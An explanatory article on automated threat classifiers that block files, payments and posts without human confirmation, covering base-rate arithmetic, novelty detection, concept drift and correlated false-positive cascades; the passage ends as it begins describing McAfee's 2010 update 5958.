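# Automated threat classifiers that act without human confirmation: false-positive cascades, abstention and escalation

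## What happens when a classifier acts alone against threats it has never seen?

A threat classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an item is to be harmful. The item may be a file, a payment, a post, an account or a request to an AI service. Antivirus software, card processors and social platforms run such models on nearly everything that reaches them, and many let the score directly trigger an action, such as quarantining a file, refusing a payment or removing a post. The action is automatic if it takes effect before any person has confirmed the verdict. The models learn from past examples, but attackers and everyone else keep producing things that resemble no past example. As a result, an automatic action that can stop a new attack in seconds sometimes also blocks something new but harmless.

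### A file, a payment and a picture

In December 2024 Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, was blocking downloads of Rockstar, a small programming language. *Windows Defender detects Trojan:Script/Wacatac.B!ml*, by Rockstar's developer (Beattie, 2024), traced the problem to a move from version 8 to version 9 of .NET, Microsoft's toolkit for writing programs. To test this, Beattie compiled a beginner's template, which only prints a greeting, to native machine code and zipped it, and Defender reported a trojan in the file.

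When Microsoft Defender encounters a file it has never seen, small models on the laptop score it first, alongside checks on its behaviour, according to Microsoft's documentation. If they reach no clear verdict, Defender sends Microsoft's servers fingerprints of the file's contents, its publisher's signature and the address it came from. Models there often return a verdict within milliseconds. If they can't, the servers can request the file itself, run it on an isolated machine to record what it does, and score it again with the extra evidence. Defender can stop the file from opening in the meantime. Microsoft's configuration guide sets the limit at 10 seconds by default, or up to 60 if an administrator extends it, after which the file may run. Defender blocks files judged to be malware or quarantines them so they can't run, and no person reviews a file at any step.

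The models output a score that rises with the likelihood of harm, and the system acts when the score exceeds a threshold. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) gives the real values for one file. On 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded a supposed Flash update that was brand-new ransomware. A neural network on Microsoft's servers scored it at 81.6%. The default threshold was 90%, which Microsoft had chosen to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran. It reached eight more customers while an isolated machine was still recording its behaviour. With that record, the score rose to 90.7%, and 14 minutes after the first download the service blocked the file for a tenth customer and everyone after.

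For those 14 minutes, the system took the ransomware later named Bad Rabbit for harmless, an error called a false negative. Beattie's greeting program was a false positive, a harmless item that the system took for a threat. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Microsoft notes that a more aggressive setting could have saved the first victim, but that setting would also have blocked every harmless program that scored between 81 and 90.

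Card payments follow the same process in less time. Visa scores a transaction in about a millisecond from more than 500 attributes and sends the score to the cardholder's bank, which approves, declines or flags the payment. Stripe's fraud filter for online shops can block a payment before it reaches the bank. The filter's manual, *Transaction risk prevention*, describes scores from 0 to 99, with 65 and above counting as elevated risk and 75 and above as high risk, which Stripe blocks by default. The manual's sample record for a payment that scored 92 has the status "not sent to network", so the customer's bank had no chance to approve it. A payment that scored 68 goes through, though some plans also queue it for a person to check. Stripe is phasing out this single cut-off. Under the newer arrangement, described in Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the shop chooses a general preference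 (more protection, more revenue or a balance) and software sets the thresholds of several separate models to match. An optional control automatically tightens those thresholds while the shop is under attack.

TikTok's automated systems inspect each picture or video before anyone can see it, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). If they find nothing, the upload appears. If they find a possible violation, they either pass it to human moderators or, where confidence is high, remove it at once. In 2024, more than 96% of the automatic removals came before the item had a single view, so the uploader was usually the only person outside the company who could object. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a two-part system on Facebook and Instagram in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech,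 and a separate system determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers. The same score can therefore lead to very different measures, depending on a rule outside the classifier.

### Why operators take the person out

The usual reasons for letting a classifier act alone are speed and volume. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, tracks "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Microsoft (2026) expects both attackers and defenders to work increasingly "at machine speed", with AI shortening the attacks. An analyst who takes an hour to get to an alert is quick by most standards but too late to stop an average breakout. Defender holds a file for 10 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read its code.

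Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* reports a daily load of about 4.5 million new malware attempts and 5 billion emails in the year to June 2025. Visa scores 65,000 transactions a second (Visa, 2024). Meta's *How technology detects violations* describes billions of posts a day, too many for thousands of reviewers to review. European law requires online platforms to file a statement for each moderation decision, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts 3.8 billion statements in six months. Of those decisions, 43% were fully automated, or about nine million a day.

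The volume of material means that machines have to do the first reading, but not that they must also act unconfirmed, because they flag far fewer items than they screen. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, and that automated detection accounted for 178 million of them. If a reviewer needs half a minute per video, which is optimistic, and works eight hours every day, watching all the uploads would take more than 400,000 reviewers. Confirming the automatic removals would take about 2,000, and TikTok already employs thousands of safety staff. The larger drawback of confirmation is delay, since a flagged video must either be hidden or stay up until somebody reviews it.

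Speed is the better reason to let a classifier act alone. This reason is much stronger for ransomware, which does permanent damage in minutes, than for most posts.

Meta recently added a third reason, that the machines make fewer mistakes. *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, announces a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems beat the existing ones in tests. In early tests on sexual solicitation by adults, the AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as the final ruling on appeals over disabled accounts. But these tests measure performance only on content that already exists, not on kinds of posts that nobody has written yet.

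### Harmless things have no final list either

No list of threats is ever complete. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two classic responses. Signature detection looks for patterns written in advance, and it has difficulty with anything new. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, so it can catch a new attack but also raises an alarm when an employee works through the night for the first time. A trained classifier falls between the two, since it generalises from examples and may catch a new virus that shares traits with old ones.

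Threats are harder to manage because harmless items keep changing too. Compilers get new versions, firms launch products, people travel and marry and change their slang, and each change produces new harmless items that can differ from the training data as much as a new attack does. Beattie's greeting program contained nothing hostile, but the tools had packed it in a new way. In *false positive?*, a forum user posting as Anonymous (2021) described compiling a file called hello.cpp, which Defender promptly reported as a trojan. When Simple Gmp (2026), in *Arelle 2.39.3 Falgged as virus*, asked why Windows had quarantined the latest version of Arelle, an open-source tool for financial reports, a maintainer replied that machine-learning detections commonly hit legitimate software, above all new releases that few people have installed. Rarity is a sensible warning sign because new malware is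 rare, but every legitimate program is also rare on the day it is released.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested security classifiers on real files and in a simulated company. A neural network that reads a program's raw bytes flagged 0.09% of harmless files for closer inspection when they came from familiar compilers, and 29.9% when they came from a family of compilers missing from its training data. The simulated company had a detector that combined many weak signals, including whether a program had never run there before, and gave less weight to signals that fired often. When little new software arrived, the detector caught 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program. When 300 new harmless programs arrived each day, the novelty signal fired so often that it lost its weight, and the detector caught 5% of those attacks.

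Similarity to known threats is no more reliable a guide than unfamiliarity. Meta illustrates this with three images: a piece of health misinformation, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A system that matches loosely will remove the true version, along with "millions of non-violating posts" by Meta's estimate, while one that matches strictly will miss the screenshot. Threats and legitimate activity overlap even more in network security. CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because the intruders had logged in with valid credentials and behaved much like staff.

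### The arithmetic of rare threats

Even a detector that handles new items well faces a limit unrelated to its design, which depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are threats. The detector's detection rate is the share of threats it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Before letting the system act on its own, an operator also needs to know its precision, the share of flagged items that are threats.

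Precision follows from the other three. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Threats make up a share b of all items and the detector flags d of them, so true alarms amount to b × d of everything screened. Harmless items make up the remaining 1 − b and the detector flags f of those, which adds false alarms amounting to (1 − b) × f. Hence:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

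Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given a threat into the probability of a threat given an alarm. If 100 of 1,000,000 files are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of malicious files with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 99 true alarms and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless files. Its precision is 99 out of roughly 1,099, or 9%, so about ten of every eleven files it quarantines are harmless. The same detector's precision can be very different if the base rate, the share of files that are malicious, changes.

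| Malicious files per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 995 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The row with 5,000 corresponds to the 0.5% of uploads that TikTok removes, treating removals as a rough stand-in for true violations. A platform with a violation rate that high can use a detector that would be harmful on a company network, where attacks are far rarer.

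As a rule of thumb, precision reaches 50% only when the false-positive rate falls to about the base rate. To reach 90% precision in the worked example, the detector could raise at most 11 false alarms per million files. Better detection hardly helps, since catching all 100 malicious files instead of 99 leaves precision at 9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate raises it to 17%. Overall accuracy is useless as a guide here, because a program that passed every file would be right 99.99% of the time, slightly more often than the detector.

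Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, using the example of a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. The network suffers two intrusions a day, each touching about 10 records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of alarms are real. At a detection rate of 70%, the share is still 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to one in a thousand, which means 100 false alarms a day on Axelsson's count of 100,000 distinct events, precision falls to about 2%, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Based on studies of control rooms in power stations and mills, Axelsson judged that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before that, when half of its warnings were false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for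 an intrusion detector, and expected the problem to get worse because faster computers write more logs without attracting proportionally more intruders.

Axelsson's alarms went to a security officer, who could ignore them. When a classifier acts alone, no one can dismiss its false alarms before they take effect, so the thousand in the worked example become a thousand quarantined files. The count can be higher if the verdict is tied to a file's fingerprint, as it was with Bad Rabbit, because it then applies to every copy on every machine.

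Two complications make the problem harder than the formula suggests. First, a high score does not guarantee high precision. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files gives a new file a score of 90%. The evidence favours malice by nine to one, but if harmless files outnumber malicious ones by 9,999 to one in actual traffic, the chance that this file is malicious is still below one in a thousand. An operator can correct the score for the true base rate, if it is known. Second, the false-positive rate does not stay where the operator set it. On a dated collection of Windows files, Canale set a threshold to give 0.1% and later measured 0.35% and 0.62%. At 0.62%, precision in the worked example drops from 9% to under 2%, even though neither the threats nor the model has changed.

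### Counting false alarms by the day

A false-positive rate also doesn't show how many false alarms a classifier will raise, because that depends on volume. At a rate of one in a thousand, a shop with a thousand orders gets about one false alarm, while a service that screens 5 billion emails a day gets about five million. Security teams therefore often set a daily limit on false alarms and measure the share of attacks the detector finds within that limit. To compute this share, they sort the alerts from highest score to lowest, work through the list until the false alarms exceed the limit, and count the attacks found so far.

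Canale's simulation, published in November 2026, shows how far this measure can depart from plain detection rates. The simulated company is based on Google's published descriptions of its own infrastructure. It has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources, which together produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack to this traffic, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. The system checked each event separately against 29 known-bad patterns, called signatures. These found 73% of the attacks but also raised 4,640 false alarms a day, or about 1% of events, a rate that would look good in a laboratory. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the signatures found 1% of the attacks, and when limited to ten, they found none.

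Other methods did much better under the same limit of ten false alarms a day. One adds up the suspicious signals about the same person, device or service, giving less weight to signals from rules that fire often, and it found 49% of the attacks. A version that also passed some of the suspicion to linked accounts and machines, and used rules that exempted known harmless activity, found 71%. If false alarms had been ignored, it would have ranked slightly behind the signatures.

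The simulation also supports Axelsson's forecast about growth. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the signatures' false alarms rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day, and the share of attacks that one of the better combined methods found within the budget fell from 62% to 32%. Each attack was now mixed in with ten times as much harmless activity. The constraint was analysts' time, not computing power, which cost less than a thirtieth of a cent per million events. The cost of analysts' time therefore determines how many doubtful cases a system can hand over.

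For a system that acts alone, the budget must instead be the number of wrongful blocks the operator is willing to cause, and able to put right, in a day. Keeping to this budget is difficult. Canale's headline figures use a cut-off chosen with knowledge of which alerts were false, which operators don't have in advance. With thresholds fixed beforehand on separate simulated companies, the better methods averaged between 8.7 and 11 false alarms a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven test companies. The simulation also makes detection easier, because every system keeps complete logs and every account can be matched to its owner. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single log source and had no tables matching accounts to owners, Canale's methods found the hired attackers' activity within the budget only once.

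## Can a classifier tell that something is new to it?

A classifier can only partly tell when something is new to it. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", and it can be very confident about items unlike anything in its training data. Since the mid-2010s researchers have added separate novelty scores, which work well when new items differ sharply from old ones. They work badly when the difference lies in something the model had no reason to learn, as it can with software built with a new compiler or a disguised attack.

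### Every item gets a known label

A neural network that sorts items into classes ends with one raw score per class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1. If a threat classifier gives a file the raw score m for "malicious" and h for "harmless", the malicious share is:

e^m ÷ (e^m + e^h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(h − m))

The classifier's verdict depends only on the gap between m and h. A file from an unseen category, one absent from the training data, still produces two raw scores and a gap, so the classifier still labels it malicious or harmless. Bendale and Boult call such a system "closed set" in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). One of their examples is a photo classifier that had no class for rocks and labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball.

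According to Bendale and Boult, only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce a small gap and a share near 50%, so a high threshold would spare few unfamiliar items. A share near 50% means that the model scores its known classes about equally, not that the item belongs to none of them.

Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in 2013 as open-set recognition. They defined "open space risk" as the risk of giving a known label to something far from every training example. An open-set recogniser has to limit both this risk and its errors on known classes. The definition does not specify how to measure "far", and most later work tries to find a suitable measure.

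Adding an "other" class to the training data is of limited help, because it can contain only examples that someone has already collected. The harmless class in a threat classifier is already a catch-all of this kind. Word processors, games and printer drivers have little in common except that they are harmless, so there is no reason to expect the classifier to put a new kind of harmless program in the same class.

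### Confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a very common type of network becomes more confident as inputs get further from its training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the input.

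A path that starts near the training data and moves outwards in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. Within that region, the gap between two raw scores grows in proportion to the distance travelled. If it grows by 1 per unit of distance, the leading class has a share of 88% after 2 units, 99.3% after 5 and 99.995% after 10. Hein and colleagues showed that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition that normally trained networks should meet. Which class leads depends on the slopes in that outer region, where there was no training data to set them.

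No rule based on the final share can therefore catch these inputs. Hein and colleagues point out that neither rescaling the shares nor refusing to answer below some level of confidence would help. But the flaw is specific to the architecture. A classifier that scores an item by its closeness to stored training examples moves towards an even split when nothing is close. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially built extra class also solves the problem for ReLU networks, because that class outscores the others far from the data.

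The theorem applies only to inputs whose values can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, and so are the bytes of a file, which take only 256 values. The proof therefore doesn't show that any particular antivirus model is overconfident about new files, and finding out requires experiments.

### How a novelty score works

The simplest remedy is to treat a low value of the largest softmax share as a sign of novelty. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made this method the standard of comparison, but also reported that the share alone is a misleading measure of confidence. Items that come from a different source than the training data are usually called "out-of-distribution".

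OpenMax, a method Bendale and Boult proposed, uses the whole list of raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities. A real photo of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for great white sharks, whales and large fish, while an image built to fool the network into seeing a hammerhead tends to raise only the hammerhead score. OpenMax measures how far an item's pattern of scores is from the typical pattern for the class it seems to belong to.

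1. For each class, average the raw-score lists of the training examples that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's typical pattern.
2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the typical pattern, and keep only the largest distances.
3. Fit a Weibull curve, a standard statistical model of extreme values, to those largest distances. The curve has a starting point t, a scale s and a shape k.
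4. For a new item, measure its distance d from the typical pattern of each leading class. The probability that it is an outlier is 1 − e^(−((d − t) ÷ s)^k), or zero if d is below t.
5. Take that proportion of the score away from the class and give it to an added class, "unknown".

Suppose a class has t = 10, s = 4 and k = 2. An item at distance 11 gets an outlier probability of 6% and keeps its label. At distance 18 the probability is 98%, and nearly all of the score moves to "unknown".

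OpenMax rejected many fooling images that had high softmax shares. It has trouble with new classes that resemble known ones, such as a new species of shark, because their patterns may be similar. It would also get very little information from a threat classifier with two outputs, since the pattern would consist of two numbers instead of the thousand from the photo classifier.

Later methods mostly measure distance among the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the raw scores. The Mahalanobis score, for example, is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the training examples spread in each direction. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this whole family is misconceived, because a network trained to separate known classes keeps the features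 that separate them, and its training doesn't reward keeping any others.

One demonstration uses a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The task doesn't require telling cats from dogs, and the network produced much the same features for pictures of both. The Mahalanobis score identified dogs as new with an AUC of 0.537. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen new item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

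Li and colleagues then tested how much a better distance measure could achieve. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and new images, which no real detector could do in advance, and it still couldn't cleanly separate the harder sets of new images from the familiar ones. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised its AUC by more than ten points on average, but those directions differed for each kind of new image, so an operator would have to know which kind to expect.

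Models that estimate how common an input is, without sorting it into classes, do not depend on labels. However, several studies have found that these models can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to the images they were trained on.

All of this evidence comes from photographs, but the argument also applies to files and payments because it concerns what training rewards. A classifier trained to separate malware from harmless programs may ignore whatever makes a new compiler's output distinctive, so that the output looks familiar, or it may treat that trait as a sign of malware, so that the output looks malicious.

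### What can be learned from familiar examples alone

Mathematical results from the last few years show that some of these failures are unavoidable, even with better methods. To learn to detect novelty, a method must use examples of familiar items alone to produce a rule that separates familiar items from new ones almost as well as the best possible rule would. No method can do this for every kind of novelty. It becomes possible under certain assumptions, for instance that new items always keep a certain distance from familiar ones.

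The formal version, in the form used by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, starts from two probability distributions. Familiar items come from D_in and new ones from D_out, and the learner receives samples from D_in only. At test time a share α of the items is new. The risk of a rule is its overall error rate:

risk = (1 − α) × (share of familiar items called new) + α × (share of new items called familiar)

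A pair (D_in, D_out) describes one possible world, and the learner is given a set of worlds that might be real. Novelty detection is learnable for that set if a single algorithm succeeds in every world in it. This means that for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm draws a finite number of samples and returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose risk is within ε of the best achievable. Learnability is uniform if the number of samples depends only on ε and δ, and non-uniform if it may also depend on the world.

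The first obstacle is that new items can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose that half of all familiar files have a form x and that half of the test files are new. In world A, no new files have the form x, so the best rule calls x familiar and makes no errors. In world B, all new files have the form x, so the best rule calls x new and has an error rate of 25%. The training samples are the same in both worlds because they contain no new files. If the algorithm calls x familiar, its error rate in world B is 50%, and if it calls x new, its error rate in world A is 25%. Either way, its error rate is 25 percentage points higher than the best rule's in one of the worlds, and more training data would not help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved general impossibility theorems for overlapping distributions.

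Even when familiar and new items never overlap, a classifier can't always learn to tell them apart. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, which could contain either more familiar items or new ones, and a rule that suits one case fails in the other. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that without further assumptions even non-uniform learning is impossible here, and they worked out which assumptions make it possible.

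| What one may assume | Learnable? | With one sample size for all worlds? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new items never coincide | No | No |
| A gap wider than some fixed distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one side changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
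| As above, and the familiar items are spread over the region with a density | Yes | No |

When a gap between familiar and new items is guaranteed, the algorithm treats everything within the gap's width of a training example as familiar and everything else as new. Each additional training example extends the region it treats as familiar, and it never classifies a new item as familiar.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test collections happen to have such gaps. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly in both subject and style, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. In security, it is risky to assume a gap because an attacker gains by closing it. Harmless new software may not have a gap either, since an updated program may share most of its code with the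 previous version.

### What MalConv had learned instead of malice

The most direct evidence on new harmless software comes from Canale, who tested a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes on programs from an unfamiliar family of compilers. The full dataset contained 184,103 Windows programs. The malware came from a public research collection, and Canale used the oldest 70% for training and the newest 15% for testing. The harmless programs came from open-source toolchains, which are sets of compilers and related tools that turn source code into a finished file.

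The raw-byte network was MalConv, published in 2018 and set here to read the first two megabytes of each program. Canale compared it with a decision-tree model using structural features, drawn from the file's header and statistics of its contents. On familiar toolchains, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files, MalConv caught 99.92% of the malware and the structural model caught 99.997%. These results reflect the data more than the models, because just counting how often each byte value occurs was enough to reach an AUC of 0.990.

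Canale excluded one family of toolchains from training. The excluded set was 3,634 harmless files built with Microsoft's compiler, including parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell.

| | MalConv, familiar toolchains | MalConv, unseen toolchain | Structural model, unseen toolchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, malware against harmless files | 0.999993 | 0.958 | 0.9996 |
| Malware caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 99.92% | 0% | 99.2% |
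| Harmless files sent for analysis at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.09% | 29.9% | not reported |

Raising the threshold could not fix this. MalConv gave 18% of the new harmless files, about 650, a score above 0.999. With a threshold high enough to limit false alarms on the new harmless files to 1%, MalConv would have caught no malware. A novelty check based on the model's confidence would also have failed, because the model's confidence was near its maximum on those 650 files.

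If one new program in a thousand is malicious, about half of the programs MalConv flags are malware when they were built with familiar toolchains, but only about one in 300 are when they were built with the unseen toolchain.

Canale concludes that the network had learned to recognise toolchains as much as malicious behaviour. Every harmless file in training carried the marks of a few toolchains, so those marks were an almost perfect sign of harmlessness, and nothing in training penalised the network for relying on them. The network then classified files without the marks as malware. A successor model that processes whole programs did no better, sending 31% of the unseen harmless files for analysis.

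Similar shortcuts turned up on other systems. On Linux, 61% of the harmless programs were in a format that can load at any memory address, compared with 0.85% of the malware, and a model using ten header fields reached an AUC of 0.998 in validation. On macOS, 65% of the malware in the training period was in a format that runs on two kinds of processor, and none of the harmless packages was. A header model's AUC fell from 0.999 in validation to 0.54 on the newest two weeks, when only 17% of the malware used that format.

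Structural features transferred to one unseen family of toolchains in the Windows comparison, but a different set of header features failed on macOS, so the Windows result doesn't show that structural features work better in general. Canale recommends running a structural model alongside the raw-byte one. The experiment also took its harmless software from open-source projects, which may be easier to tell from malware than the mix of software on an ordinary company's machines.

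### Drift

Holding a toolchain out of the training data simulates a sudden change. In service, most change is spread over months, as malware authors revise their programs and software firms release updates. Concept drift is the term for these changes in the relation between an item's features and its correct label. Some of the drift is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers submit early versions to public scanning services and keep modifying the code until no scanner flags it.

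Earlier research often hid the problem by splitting old and new files at random between training and test sets, so models were trained on malware newer than some of the files they were tested on. TESSERACT, a 2019 study of Android malware classifiers, showed that this practice inflates results, as does testing with an unrealistic share of malware. The remedy is to train on the earliest months of data, fix the threshold on those same months, and test on each later month separately.

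Canale followed that procedure on a collection of dated Windows files, training on three months and testing on the next eleven. AUC never fell below 0.9986, even though the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged several times as many in two of the months. The share of a month's malware that came from families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18%. The model caught between 70% and 96% of that malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families.

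Monthly retraining had mixed results. In February it cut the false-positive rate from 0.62% to 0.03%, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 98.6% to 95.9%. In January it lowered the false-positive rate only from 0.35% to 0.34%. Canale advises watching how often the threshold is triggered, because AUC measures only the ranking and can stay high when the threshold no longer works well.

Retraining also needs fresh labels, which usually come from experts and arrive late, so researchers have looked for signs of drift that don't require labels. Transcend, from 2017, compares a new file with past members of the class the classifier assigned to it. If the classifier labels a file a trojan but only 3 of 1,000 known trojans are at least as unusual, the file's p-value is 0.003, and Transcend withholds the verdict. A 2022 successor, Transcendent, improved the calibration.

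Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, applied a similar idea to whole batches. They sorted 23,190 Android malware samples by date into batches of 50. They fitted a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary round the bulk of a data set, to one batch and counted how many samples in the next fell outside the boundary. If the proportion changed by more than a set amount, they retrained the classifier.

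A small neural network averaged 82.5% accuracy without retraining. Retraining it on every batch raised this to 96.7%, and retraining only after a drift alarm gave 94.9% with about 65% fewer retrainings. These figures are optimistic because the experimenters tuned each model on its own test data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The task was to tell one malware family from another, and the data included no harmless software.

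That omission seems to matter. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), Kalný, Jureček and Stamp trained decision trees on successive two-month periods and tested whether changes in the features the trees relied on could predict changes in accuracy. For telling malware families apart, the best signal had an average correlation of 0.419 with the change in accuracy (1 would be perfect and 0 useless), compared with 0.230 for Transcendent's rejection rate.

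For telling malware from harmless files, the best signal was weaker and inconsistent in direction. The correlation was about 0.8 for one family, Wacatac, and −0.85 for another, so an operator could not tell whether a rise in the signal meant better or worse results. Accuracy at telling Wacatac from harmless files fell to 60% in the middle of the year. Wacatac is also the name Defender gave Beattie's greeting program.

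Much less is known about drift in harmless software, which is the drift that causes false positives. *LFreeDA* (2025), a method for adapting Windows malware detectors without new labels, was tested on the assumption that harmless files stay roughly stable, because the available ones carry no dates. A 2023 study of Android malware by Chow and colleagues found that harmless apps contributed little to drift. Canale's test with a held-out toolchain found that harmless software on Windows can contribute a great deal. The two findings are compatible if harmless software changes little in most months and a lot when a widely used tool gets a new version, but none of these studies has followed harmless Windows software over time to check.

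### Unfamiliar and harmful are separate judgements

A single threat score cannot show separately whether something is unfamiliar and whether it is harmful. Bad Rabbit was both, Beattie's greeting program was unfamiliar but harmless, and an intruder using a stolen password looks familiar but is harmful. MalConv shows how easily a classifier can label a file malicious because it differs from the harmless files in its training data.

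There is a serious argument for merging the two judgements on purpose. New attacks do their damage before anyone has an example to train on, and attackers have to keep changing their tools to get past existing defences. Novelty should therefore be more common among threats than among harmless items, which makes it evidence of harm. How strong the evidence is follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

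odds of harm after seeing novelty = odds before × (share of threats that are unfamiliar ÷ share of harmless items that are unfamiliar)

Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious and an operator wants 90% of blocked files to be malware. The odds that a file is malicious must then rise from 1 in 999 to 9 to 1 before it is blocked, a factor of about 9,000. Even if every malicious file were unfamiliar, novelty alone could justify a block only if fewer than one harmless file in 9,000 were unfamiliar. If only 18% of malicious files were unfamiliar, the highest monthly share of new-family malware in Canale's data, the limit would be one in 50,000, and a single compiler update would make enough harmless files unfamiliar to exceed it.

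Similarly, in two sets of real logs, roughly one new event in a thousand was hostile. In the Los Alamos login records, Canale counted about 509,000 connections between users and machines that had not occurred in the first week, and the hired attackers made 511 of them. In a set of records from a monitored server, 137 of about 129,000 new interactions were part of an attack. Looking only at new events narrowed the search considerably, since the Los Alamos records contain more than a billion events, but blocking everything new would have been wrong 99.9% of the time.

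Novelty is a much better reason for suspicion where harmless novelty is rare, as on a server that runs the same few programs all year. In Canale's simulated company, 300 new harmless programs a day had made novelty nearly worthless as a signal. Using MalConv to score each new program separately for harm restored detection to 95%, with 1.6 false alarms a day. With 3,000 new programs a day, there were still only 5.3 false alarms a day.

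That success depended on familiar toolchains. When the new programs came from the unseen toolchain, the same score raised 57 false alarms a day at 300 programs and 539 at 3,000. MalConv was also reacting to novelty, so its judgement of harm was no longer separate from the judgement of novelty. Two signals that fail for the same reason can't check each other, so an operator who combines a novelty score with a threat score needs to test them on new harmless items, as Canale did, before treating their agreement as confirmation.

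A classifier can also be wrong about files that look familiar. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a design for analysing malware in computer memory, cites cases of drift in which files keep their usual features but the meaning of those features changes, so a model detects nothing unusual and still misclassifies the files. The design does not use novelty to reach a verdict. It sends a file that doesn't closely match any known malware family to a more robust test or to an analyst, because forcing it into a known class may be unsafe.

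## How does one wrong verdict spread, and what stops it?

A wrong verdict spreads when many machines act on it at the same time. It does the most harm when they remove something that other software needs, especially if the machine needs it to receive the correction. Security companies limit this damage by testing new detections on known-good files, protecting critical files, sending each update to a small group first, and stopping when the number of blocks rises sharply. These controls delay or restrict a response, which is a drawback when an attack is also spreading.

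### The arithmetic of shared verdicts

Suppose a million machines each check a harmless file, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly blocking it. On average, one machine blocks the file. The chance that none do is 37%, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in nine million.

Now suppose that all the machines rely on a single verdict from their security company, and that this verdict has the same probability of being wrong. The average is still one failure, since 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1, but either all the machines fail or none do. The standard deviation, the typical distance of the count from its average, rises from 1 machine to 1,000.

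A company that issues 1,000 such verdicts a day can expect a total failure about once every 1,000 days. Independent errors would break just as many machines over that period, but only about 1,000 a day. Help desks can cope with that, but not with a million broken machines in one morning.

Sharing verdicts also has a large benefit. It protected everyone after Bad Rabbit's first nine victims, and it lets a single correction repair every machine it reaches. Machines differ in their versions and settings, so a wrong verdict usually breaks only some of them.

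### McAfee update 5958

In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee was trying to catch a new virus, W32/Wecorl.a. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) quotes a McAfee spokesperson, who said the virus attacks critical Windows programs and hides deep in memory. McAfee's researchers wrote a detection that passed the company's quality tests, and McAfee released it in update 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April.

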